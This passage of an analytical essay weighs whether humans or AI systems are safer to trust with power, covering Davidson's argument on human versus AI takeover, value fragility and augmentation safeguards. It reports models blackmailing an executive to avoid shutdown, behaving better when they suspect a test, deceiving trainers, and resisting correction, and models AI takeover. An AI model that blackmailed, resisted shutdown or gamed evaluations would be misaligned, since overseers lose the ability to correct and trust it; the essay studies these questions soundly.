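A better standard might be what people would endorse if they had more knowledge and plenty of time to think. Humans have an advantage by this standard because their reflection starts from the values in question. However, Dai thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He adds that people often hold moral views to gain status and rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status.

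Even excellent philosophers can explore only a small part of an argument. If every argument has three serious replies, and each reply has three more, ten rounds produce 59,049 (3¹⁰) lines of argument. Two philosophers who have read the same few hundred can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. An AI could explore many more, but it might choose unpromising ones or write more than any human could read. So by this standard, a human is a better guide than a machine only if the human can reflect well and other people would reach similar conclusions by reflecting.

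There might also be a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, like the truths of arithmetic. A very intelligent machine or an augmented human might discover it before the rest of us. Yudkowsky's institute began with a similar assumption, that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence leads to moral truth, according to *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*. On the usual view, moral truth lies entirely outside nature, and we can only guess at it using intuitions that nature gave us. Some philosophers believe that reason can reach it, but Carlsmith finds it implausible that reason would lead every sufficiently intelligent mind to the same answer.

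A machine that found the moral truth might also not be motivated to act on it, just as a psychopath can know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway. And if a machine concluded that morality required something nearly everyone found horrible, we would have no way to tell whether it understood morality better than we do or was badly mistaken.

### Would other people's paradise be yours?

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. If a superintelligence shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with one perfect experience repeated forever. He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come in detail from human morals.

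In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't limited to machines. Some of his friends think that endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, or that it wouldn't matter if people spent their lives in a pleasant simulation. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would be nearly as dangerous to him as a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

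Suppose that Ann cares only about pleasure. Ben thinks that a life needs both pleasure and variety, and is only as good as whichever is scarcer. Each of them can spend ten units of resources as they like:

| | Pleasure | Variety | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet weekend | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A good holiday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann's ideal future | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's ideal future | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

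Ann and Ben agree exactly about weekends and holidays, and could be friends for fifty years without noticing any difference in their values, yet Ann's ideal future is worthless to Ben. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines near San Francisco that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

Reflection might bring people's values closer together, but Carlsmith says nobody has given good evidence that it would. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will find out when the bridge falls, but someone with the wrong idea of a good life may get everything he wants and never discover his mistake. Yudkowsky was explaining how an AI's goals could go wrong, but the same is true of a human's.

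Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If only your exact values can produce a good future, you can't trust anyone else with power. You can't even trust yourself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. He rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But he argues that anyone who condemns AI on these grounds has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't condemn most of humanity.

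He thinks the balance of power is part of the answer. People with different values live together tolerably well because none of them can remake the world alone. If Ann and Ben had five units of resources each, Ben could make a future worth 2.5 to him, which is much better than nothing. But a balance among machines wouldn't help Ben if none of them cared about anything he valued and he had nothing to bargain with.

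A commenter on the essay objected that if powerful beings with other values are always bad for us, ordinary population growth must be bad for us too. Yet few people would expect life to be better with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. Another commenter replied that most newcomers care about others and behave decently when nobody is watching, and that growth would be terrible if 90 per cent of them were sociopaths. That seems right, so we can't judge a new population of AI systems without knowing what they are like.

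### Could an unaligned AI still be a good successor?

*Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether we might be content to leave the universe to an AI that didn't share our goals. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more.

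Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI might recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it. He was very unsure, and thought more work could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90. On his guess, a typical unaligned AI falls far below the standard, but some could still meet it. His best candidate, in a plan he admitted was completely insane, was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation much as we evolved on Earth. He saw no strong reason to think its people would be worse than us if their planets were 10 per cent smaller than ours.

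Christiano also warned that an AI can deserve kind treatment without deserving to be in control. People who think of AI systems as humanity's children may want to let them choose their own future. Christiano replied that it is just as realistic to compare them with the companies people create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. Developers could also train such an AI to seem lovable, so that anyone who objected looked heartless. He therefore preferred an aligned AI, which would give people more time to think and let them hand over control later if they wished.

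*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often put a low value on unaligned AI because they picture the paperclip maximiser. A Twitter poll is weak evidence for this, but the underlying point is fair, because real AI systems learn from human writing and may develop goals much closer to ours than making paperclips. They could also develop goals that look close to ours but diverge under pressure, as Ann's and Ben's do.

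### What do we know about people?

We have thousands of years of evidence about humans. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, needs company and wants their children to live. People who disagree about taxes or religion still want a breathable atmosphere. Even strangers can make good guesses about what would please or frighten each other, because they have similar bodies and brains.

We also know roughly how bad people can be. Perhaps one in a hundred is a psychopath, and societies have had a long time to develop locks, contracts and courts to deal with them. These defences often fail, but we have no comparable experience with machines. An AI might have an aim that no human has ever had, and we might not notice until the AI was powerful enough to pursue it.

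This is the best reason to trust humans first, though it applies most strongly to people with ordinary abilities and limited power. Strong augmentation might cause a person's values to drift, and even someone whose values stayed the same could face choices nobody has faced before.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, sees less difference between the two cases. He expects AI systems to work largely within existing institutions, as he thinks genetically engineered humans would. He was writing about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It seemed to behave ethically, and he thought this was more likely because its training in good behaviour had carried over to new situations than because it was hiding its real aims. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, but developers have since built systems that can act on their own for hours, and have learned more about how these systems behave.

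### How have AI systems behaved?

*Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 leading AI models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

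The researchers had designed the situation to leave few alternatives to blackmail, so these figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use. In a further test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

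Training can improve a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 rules against deception and secret rule-breaking. Its rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which probably explains some of the improvement.

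An AI could also do serious harm without wanting to hurt people. For example, AI agents taking a test of their hacking ability might break into a real company because its computers might show how the test is scored. The victims would be harmed as much as if the agents had meant them harm, but the break-in would not suggest that the agents hated humans or wanted to rule them. In that respect, the agents would be more like Christiano's automated PepsiCo than Vinge's fang and talon.

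If a newer model completed such an attack more often than an older one, it might be less scrupulous or just more skilful. A low success rate can likewise reflect a lack of skill rather than better values.

### What can behaviour tell us about values?

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a "young businessperson". A child inherits a huge company and has to choose an adult to run it. An honest candidate and one who plans to rob the company will both give sensible answers at the interview, and the child knows too little about business to tell them apart.

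Suppose you think there is an even chance that an AI has good values. A good AI passes 99 per cent of your tests. A bad one recognises most of them as tests and passes 90 per cent. If the AI passes one, the chance that it is good becomes:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

You learn almost nothing from a single pass. If the AI fails, the chance that it is good falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent. You would learn more from a long run of passes, unless the bad AI is skilled at recognising every test of that kind.

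Humans can also behave well for an audience. A politician may be charming to voters and vile to her staff. But we usually see people over many years, including when they are ill, drunk or unaware that anyone is watching, and we know from our own feelings what usually motivates people. We lack that background knowledge about AIs. The experiments on copies that Beren described may eventually help us understand machines' values better than one another's, but that will be difficult while models behave better when a situation looks like a test.

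### Obedience, good values and bad owners

An AI can be safe because it does as its owner tells it, or because it has good values of its own. People who prefer machines to humans, or humans to machines, sometimes run these two cases together:

| | Whose values decide? | Could it refuse a wicked order? | How might it go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented humans | Their own | Yes | Power, manipulation or unfamiliar choices might defeat their judgement |
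| AI that obeys its owner | The owner's | No | The owner might be cruel, foolish or easily fooled |
| AI with good values of its own | The AI's | Yes | Developers might think they had built one when they hadn't |
| Misaligned AI | The AI's | Yes, but it might refuse a good one too | It might pursue its own aims at our expense |

An obedient AI is only as good as the person giving the orders. If a vain ruler asks for flattering news, it will supply it. He may also ask it to help change both himself and the machine. Each change could alter the judgement he uses to approve the next, so he might eventually accept changes he would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, the AI would need some idea of which requests to resist, and it would then no longer be purely obedient.

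Some people who have debated this with Dai would therefore prefer AI with good values of its own, which would refuse to help with a massacre. Others reply that developers might get the values slightly wrong. They imagine an assistant that has learned never to write erotica and, once it becomes superintelligent, decides that sexual desire itself is immoral and removes it from everyone. They argue that somebody could at least tell an obedient AI to stop.

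The choice depends on how far you trust each party. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI will obey, and an 80 per cent chance that its owner will use it well:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

If we ignore the chance to correct mistakes, an AI with its own values is a better choice than an obedient AI only if you are more than 72 per cent sure that its values are good. If Vinge and Dai persuade you that there is only a 50 per cent chance that the owner will use an obedient AI well, that threshold falls to 45 per cent. But their arguments give you no new evidence about the machine's values. If you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that those values were good, your estimate should stay the same, and the obedient AI is still the better choice.

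When an AI strays outside its authorised task, that counts against relying on either its owner's values or its own. The AI is less obedient than its owner needs, and its straying gives us no reason to think its values are better than the owner's.

In an exchange with Dai, a contributor argued that we should leave philosophical thinking to AI because Claude already reasons better about philosophy, and starts from better values, than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. The contributor offered no test of this. Dai asked what answers Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his own company's AI. AI systems may give different people very different answers, and a machine's values come partly from the company that trained it.

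## Would a human who seized power be worse than an AI that did?

Most people would never try to seize a country, even if they had the chance, so a comparison of human and AI takeovers should consider the people and AI systems likely to attempt one, rather than average ones. Davidson (2025) attempts this comparison in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He asks whether one person using AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI taking over for itself. He calls his answer a rough research note and has limited confidence in it, but he leans towards thinking that the human would be worse.

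### Why might the average AI be kinder?

Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. People fall far short of those standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 struck him as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind. That fairly describes how the models talked to customers, but it may not describe how they behave under pressure, since several leading models tried to blackmail an executive in Anthropic's tests later that year.

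He attributes the difference to what each kind of mind is rewarded for. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Children are often rewarded for selfishness too, as when a boy escapes punishment by blaming his sister for a broken window. AI models can pick up selfishness from human writing, but developers then reward them for answers that seem nice and helpful. As Beren also noted, developers can watch a model far more closely than parents can watch a child.

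An AI's answer can seem helpful when it isn't. If a very capable AI convinces its trainers that it has done a better job than it has, they will reward it for deceiving them. Davidson calls this a big question mark. He hopes developers can solve it in stages, starting with systems they can still supervise. One commenter thought it quite unlikely that anyone could detect selfishness in a superhuman AI.

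Some commenters in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought the case against humans was too harsh. People often offer an even split in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People also talk more nicely than they act, and an AI with something to gain might do the same. AI models have nothing at stake when they play such games, so they give up nothing by being generous.

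Companies have a reason to make their models behave well, because a single rude model talks to millions of customers. The same commenter compared this with restaurant chains, which often give better service than independent restaurants because they have more reputation to lose. But a company's concern for its reputation would hardly restrain an AI that had already taken over the world.

### How can the better group produce the worse ruler?

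Suppose we could score values on a single scale where higher is better. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. The human spread reflects real differences between people, while the AI spread mostly reflects our ignorance of what a future AI would value. It might be kinder than any human, or it might care only about something we find pointless.

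Now suppose that only minds scoring below −1 would seize power. For a normal curve, the average of everyone below a cut-off is:

average below the cut-off = mean − spread × (height of the curve at the cut-off ÷ share below it)

The height comes from the standard normal curve, after measuring the cut-off in standard deviations from the group's own mean. The cut-off is 1 standard deviation below the human mean and 0.67 below the AI mean, so:

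people: 0 − 1 × (0.242 ÷ 0.159) ≈ −1.5

AI: 1 − 3 × (0.319 ÷ 0.252) ≈ −2.8

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 3 |
| Share scoring below −1 | 16% | 25% |
| Average values of those below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

AI has better values than humans on average, but an AI that seizes power has worse values than a human who does. Similarly, a restaurant may serve better food than its neighbour on most nights but have a much less reliable kitchen. Among the meals that people send back, the worst will probably be from the usually better restaurant.

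These numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with the same reversal and accepts it as a reason to worry more about AI. How much more we should worry depends on the spread. If the AI average stays at 1, an AI that seizes power is worse than a human who does unless the AI spread is below about 1.25.

Davidson thinks the gap between a human and an AI that seized power is smaller than many people fear, because he doesn't expect AI to have alien values. In his view, the world divides naturally into broad concepts that humans and AI will both learn. He also expects developers to try hard to make AI care about things that humans consider good, and to largely succeed.

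A critic replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. In one well-known case, a network that was supposed to identify tumours had learned to identify the measuring sticks in the photographs. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't quite answer Davidson, because a measuring stick is a human concept, so the network's goal was wrong but not alien. The critic accepted this and appealed instead to an intuition that goals will become harder for us to understand as systems grow more complex, but admitted that there was no strong evidence for it.

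An AI's values might also change as it learns more. Davidson says that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that this view didn't survive later discoveries. An AI could move just as far from what its developers taught it. But a human ruler's values could change too, so he thinks people overstate this concern.

### Bad values or a refusal to defer?

Davidson then says his graph isn't quite right. Anyone who cares only about results has a reason to want power, whether the aim is to cure malaria or to put up statues of himself. Most people hold back because they respect the law and other people's property and freedom. The equivalent form of deference in an AI is a willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off.

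If an AI seizes power, its developers have clearly failed to teach it deference. They have probably also done worse than they hoped at teaching it good values, but the seizure is weaker evidence of that. Some researchers, including people at MIRI, suspect that deference is unnatural for a capable mind with goals of its own. If so, developers could fail to teach deference for reasons unrelated to kindness.

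Suppose, then, that only minds more than two standard deviations below their group's average in deference seize power. On average, such minds are 2.37 standard deviations below. What this implies about their values depends on the correlation between deference and values:

average values = mean − correlation × spread × 2.37

If the correlation is 0.8 in people and 0.3 in AI:

people: 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 2.37 ≈ −1.9

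AI: 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 2.37 ≈ −1.1

Now the human is worse, but nobody has measured either correlation, and small changes can reverse the result again. If the correlation is 0.8 for people, the AI is worse once its own correlation is above 0.41. If both groups have the same correlation, the AI is worse whenever that correlation is above 0.21. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires deference and good values to be considerably more strongly correlated in people than in AI.

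There is some reason to think that people who are willing to seize power are also unkind. Someone who would betray his colleagues and shoot the palace guards probably has little feeling for others in general. But the link isn't perfect even in humans. In April 1974, Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later. In an AI, deference and kindness may depend on different parts of the training. But the same developers do both parts with similar methods, so if one part fails, it is more likely that the other has failed too.

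Developers could estimate how strongly resisting correction correlates with treating people badly in AIs. They would train a few hundred small models, varying how well each is trained to accept correction and to treat people well, then check whether the models that resist correction also treat people badly. Developers could also try to convince a model that it already controls the world and see what it does, but models can often tell when someone is testing them.

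To study people, historians could compare officers who joined a coup with officers of the same rank who had the chance and refused. They would have to rely on what others wrote about them before the coup, because a successful plotter can rewrite the record of his past. Neither study would reveal much about a superintelligence, but together they might show whether 0.8 and 0.3 are roughly correct.

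### Would a human ruler be crueller?

An AI that wanted to cover the Earth with factories might kill everyone in the way, but it would have no reason to torture them. Davidson thinks a human is more likely than an AI to do something truly evil, out of sadism or revenge. One commenter listed other human motives for making people suffer, including envy, religious dogma, tradition and ideas of justice, and saw little reason for most AI systems to share them.

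This could matter more than the averages. Suppose that a lifeless future is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100. Say that an AI takeover is worth 20 on average, and a human takeover 40, unless the ruler is a sadist who never dies, in which case it is worth −500. The human takeover is then the better gamble only if the chance of such a sadist is below:

(40 − 20) ÷ (40 + 500) ≈ 0.04

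If the sadist's world is worth only −100, the threshold rises to about 14 per cent. The findings on dark traits suggest that ruthless people are overrepresented in top positions, but we can't infer from them how many of those people would keep torturing others for centuries.

A ruler may also become less cruel once nobody can threaten him. Davidson notes that people with dark traits often harm others to get something, such as a promotion or a rival's silence. Someone who already rules the world and has all the wealth he could want has less reason to harm people.

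But rulers also have practical reasons for kindness. A commenter observed that Hitler looked after his inner circle, probably because he needed its cooperation, while he murdered millions of other people. The commenter thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with people or machines he preferred.

King Leopold II of Belgium had to share power with a parliament at home, but he ran the Congo as his private property from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and shot villagers to make them collect rubber, and millions of people died. Leopold wanted the rubber, and a ruler with machines to collect it wouldn't have needed to terrorise anyone. But Leopold showed very little concern for people whose consent he didn't need. Secure power removes practical reasons for both cruelty and kindness, so how a secure ruler treats people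 depends heavily on what the ruler wants for its own sake.

Some optimists go further and argue that secure power would improve most people. A ruler with no rivals to fear could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and over the centuries an honest AI adviser could help him become wiser. That may be true of some people, but people often improve because they have failed or been criticised, and this ruler could order his machines to protect him from both.

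### Competence and the wrong kind of training

Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might mishandle a stand-off in which each side threatens the other with disaster, or permit research into a technology that destroys civilisation. An AI clever enough to take over the world would probably avoid these mistakes.

He admits, however, that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well. Anyone who used AI to seize the world would have excellent advice available, so the difference depends on whether they would follow it. Competence is also valuable only when it serves a decent aim, and an AI that wanted something worthless would be very good at getting it.

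His most damaging caveat is that he expected training to change. When he wrote, developers shaped a model's character mostly by rewarding it for being helpful, honest and harmless. He expected later systems to spend far more of their training on games, programming and other tasks that a computer can mark automatically. That would reward habits such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything that isn't strictly necessary. These habits are useful in a software engineer, but a world run by a mind that cared about little else might contain almost nothing that people value.

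He still expects such an AI to care somewhat about people, since developers would keep giving it some training in kindness. The amount would probably depend on the job. An AI counsellor would get a lot, but an AI that planned deliveries might get very little. He suggests training AIs that work as programmers in a simulated company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be marked on how well they treated them.

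### What did the critics say?

A commenter, probably the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, said that people had often discussed the question when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He remembered that various people on the forum had also considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better. He held the same view after reading Davidson's arguments, though with significant uncertainty. He also pointed out that many readers seemed to take the title's "might be worse" as "will be worse on average".

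Someone posting as evhub thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. Evhub agreed with Davidson if alignment is easy, as it might be if developers used only a little reward-based training. But evhub expected developers to use much more training that rewards results, and thought this would make alignment harder. Davidson asked whether that would make an AI takeover worse or only more likely. Evhub thought it would do both, because an AI that was harder to align would also have worse values after taking over.

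Another commenter was more pessimistic and argued that a clever enough AI will behave perfectly during training whatever its goals are, like the dishonest candidate in Cotra's analogy. On this view, the AI average in the example should start far below zero, and Davidson's corrections for selection hardly matter. The two sides disagree mainly about how well alignment is likely to go, which reasoning about takeovers cannot settle.

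The other main objection was that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want, such as love or fear, has to come from other people, while an AI might have no such need. One reply was that an uncaring dictator could replace his subjects with AI companions who were funnier, more attractive and more obliging. Davidson adds that some people wouldn't mind humanity's extinction in itself. The researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "successionism" for views that could lead someone to that position.

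People may also escape from a tyranny, whereas extinction is permanent. If they have a 10 per cent chance of escaping a dictatorship each decade, they have a 65 per cent chance of escaping within a century. Critics of Davidson's view argued that there is hope because a human ruler can die, change his mind or have kinder children. Others replied that the ruler would ask his AI how to prevent all this, and that it might make him immortal. These replies are convincing only if the AI can do these things. Until it can, the chance of recovery is a strong reason to prefer the human.

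One commenter argued that people who work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment only just succeeds with worlds where it only just fails, because their work can make a difference mainly when the outcome is close. An AI that was almost aligned would be more likely to keep some human values, so a takeover by it would look less terrible than AI takeover does on average.

Later in 2025, when discussing *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson again said only that takeover by one person might be worse than takeover by an AI. He thought that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI.

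### Does the comparison apply to augmented humans?

Davidson's comparison applies most directly to cognitive tools, because the human in it takes over with the help of an obedient AI. Someone with an improved brain might gain power without seizing it. Voters could elect her, or a government could appoint her to the kind of research team MIRI has in mind.

That removes much of the selection. In the examples, a randomly chosen person's values score 0 on average, while those of an AI that seizes power score −2.8 or −1.1, so the person is better in both cases. Although only the AI has gone through the selection, this is the right comparison for anyone who thinks, as MIRI does, that advanced AI would take power without permission. If people freely handed power to a randomly chosen AI, its values would score 1 on average, making it a better choice than the random person.

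Powerful jobs don't go to random people, though. Suppose only people more than one standard deviation below average in deference are pushy enough to get them. With the same correlation of 0.8, their values average −1.2, slightly worse than the −1.1 of the AI in the second example. An augmented leader would keep her advantage only if she could get the job without being very ruthless.

Augmentation might also make people's values more varied, if it changes their brains in untried ways. In the first example, raising the human spread from 1 to 2 lowers the average for those who seize power from −1.5 to −2.3, more than halfway to the AI's −2.8.

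The comparison also depends on the kind of power seized. A contributor to *What do you imagine when you imagine taking over the world* distinguishes a ruler who has authority over the whole world but keeps ordinary human limits, as Napoleon did in his empire, from one who can have whatever he wants. In 1808 Napoleon made his brother Joseph king of Spain, and the Spanish rebelled. A smarter emperor might have foreseen the rebellion, but he would still have needed sleep, grown old and depended on his generals.

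An augmented person without powerful AI would be a ruler like Napoleon, though she would make fewer mistakes. Most of Davidson's argument is about rulers who have powerful AI. If an augmented person also had an army of obedient AI systems, her extra 50 IQ points would add little to her power, and her character would matter far more.

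## Which safeguards could keep augmentation from strengthening rulers?

Making augmentation available to everyone would give more people the means to cause mass harm, as Persson and Savulescu fear, but limiting it to a few may give them power over everyone else. A safeguard also has to keep working when a ruler wants it to stop, so we should ask whether each one would still work if the ruler controlled it. In December 2015 Venezuela's governing party lost a parliamentary election and used its last weeks in control of parliament to put allies on the supreme court. In March 2017 the court announced that it was taking over parliament's powers, though it partly backed down within days.

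### Should everyone have access?

Benson-Tilsen favours open access to augmentation, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he calls restricting access "largely infeasible". He doesn't think inventors must share a new method as soon as it works, and he accepts that early versions will be expensive. But he expects that shutting people out for long would cause a lot of justified conflict, which would make the restriction hard to maintain. A country that kept augmentation to itself might also frighten its rivals into building advanced AI faster.

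The writer tsvibt describes two ways narrow access to augmentation could go wrong. People who already want to break society's rules might capture the technology, or decent people might get it first and start breaking the rules once nobody could stop them. Giving access only to decent people would help with the first problem but not the second. With wide access, the law-abiding majority would be better able to restrain both groups.

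Some evidence already suggests that people can get around restrictions. British clinics are allowed to select embryos only to avoid disease, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients had used data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data, then sent it to Herasight in the United States for an IQ prediction. A ruler could also fund his own programme. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one contributor guessed that strong genetic augmentation might be possible to develop within five or ten years for $200 million to $1 billion, a sum many rulers could raise.

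Few people use even the weak form of augmentation now on sale. Companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have resulted, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Even 500 babies would be about one in 7,000 of one year's births in the United States.

Prices for embryo testing vary widely. One woman paid Nucleus about $10,000, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* says that Herasight's full service costs $50,000, while a health-only version without IQ costs about $20,000. The commenter calls the omission a red flag, because predicting IQ costs almost nothing extra once a company has the embryo's DNA sequence. Herasight could instead give customers who buy the cheaper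 version an older IQ score.

Sequencing is becoming cheap. In April 2026 GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced a test for less than $500 per embryo, or under $5,000 for ten, though it doesn't yet include polygenic scores. At that price, IVF is the largest cost for most American families, and Live Science notes that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it. Another commenter on the guide found a Czech clinic that listed IVF for about €3,300.

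If the price of embryo testing fell, many parents might be interested. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), over half of the 1,467 Americans surveyed supported testing embryos for non-medical traits such as low intelligence or antisocial behaviour. When participants had to choose an embryo, they used medical and non-medical information to a similar extent. The results were similar among 623 people in China. The choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't have to go through IVF or pay for it.

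Some people in the industry expect access to stay unequal. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that an investor in Nucleus compared future embryo selection to a trust fund. Although a gain of six IQ points won't turn rich families into a ruling class, a gain of 50 might help do so. Governments would therefore need to make access fair before gains that large went on sale.

A ruler could close the clinics or reserve them for loyal families, but he couldn't take intelligence away from people who already had it, and some parents could go abroad. Open access would therefore partly survive his control if it began before he took power and in more than one country. Open access wouldn't reduce the number of people clever enough to design a weapon, so governments would have to control dangerous materials and laboratories, regardless of who wanted to use them.

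Even with open access, some people would be augmented first. If this first generation formed the close community that Benson-Tilsen lists as a possible worry, society might also trust its members too much. If 101 advisers each judge a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and think independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all think alike, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, but their advice will sound more convincing because it is unanimous.

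### Who would choose the researchers?

MIRI's plan needs a selected team, at least for the work on superintelligence. Its conditions, listed on the If Anyone Builds It website, are that the team members are visibly altruistic from the start, that their enhancement is slow, and that their institution has well-designed incentives.

The first condition is hard to combine with the most promising methods, because they act on embryos, and an embryo can't show altruism. A selection committee could judge the parents, but kind parents sometimes have cruel children. The committee would do better to wait until the augmented children had grown up and then recruit from among them, as universities recruit now. That would work best with open access to augmentation, because the committee would have more people to choose from and no family would have had to promise it a child.

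Enhancing people in small steps would also take far longer with embryos than with adults. If an adult treatment added ten IQ points at a time and doctors watched the patient for a year after each step, a gain of 50 points would take five years. The doctors could stop if the patient became cruel or reckless. With embryos, each step would take a generation, so five steps would take more than a century. MIRI would have to accept larger steps in embryos or wait for an adult treatment that nobody has invented.

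Then somebody has to choose the team. A president could pick people loyal to him, and a private foundation would answer only to its donors. Several countries could each appoint some members and have the power to remove them, but they might be unable to agree on anything.

The institution could remove members more easily if the grounds for removal didn't require anyone to understand the research. It could dismiss researchers for holding secret meetings or keeping inspectors out, without first working out what they might be hiding. This wouldn't catch a researcher who followed every rule but made a disastrous mistake in the mathematics, so the institution would also need a second team, with no stake in the first team's success, to check the work.

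A good team can also lose control of its work to the ruler who pays for it. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the American atomic bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Truman never saw the petition, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. The scientists had more influence once they organised outside the project. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

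A ruler who controlled the institution could undo all three of MIRI's conditions by replacing the altruists, speeding up the enhancement and changing the incentives. The main remaining check would be that the researchers could resign.

### Could moral enhancement make rulers safer?

Persson and Savulescu hope drugs or genetic changes could improve people's morals. In 2008 they argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. A would-be dictator is one example.

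Harris objects that people need the freedom to do wrong. He draws on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made people able to stand, "though free to fall". Harris thinks there would be no virtue in behaving well if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible. Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. A father who could never bring himself to hit his child still decides how to treat her, and a drug that made a violent father equally reluctant would leave him just as free.

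In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder. They accept that people would lose the freedom to commit such crimes, but argue that the benefit could be worth the loss. Harris's objection is more convincing against this machine than against a drug that makes people kinder. A ruler who controlled the machine could also use it to prevent disobedience.

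The available drugs do much less. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues asked volunteers how much money they would entrust to a stranger. After sniffing oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of those who sniffed a placebo. But each group had only 29 people, and when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues tested 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect on trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues also reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, an effect that would be undesirable in a nationalist leader.

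In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers became less likely to approve of killing one person to save several others. Harris and Sarah Chan questioned whether this was a moral improvement, since more people would die. The volunteers also became less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

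A ruler might welcome that last effect, because people who trusted strangers and put up with unfair treatment would be easier to exploit. He could order the drugs for them while taking none himself. Benson-Tilsen gives the danger of coercion as a reason for caution about letting people alter traits such as kindness. The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it should also be covert, but then nobody could check whether the ruler had taken the drugs too.

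A law could require candidates, before taking office, to take a treatment meant to make them kinder. But the effects of a drug wear off, and a president could dismiss the doctor who prescribed it. A permanent treatment would avoid this problem, but mistakes couldn't be undone. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a leader has become kinder or is only pretending.

### Could a test keep dangerous people out of power?

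Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of dark traits that are hard to fake, so that institutions can screen people before giving them power. Suppose 1,000 people apply for senior posts and 5 per cent of them have extreme dark traits. A test flags 80 per cent of those with the traits (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
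|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dark traits | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 855 | 950 |
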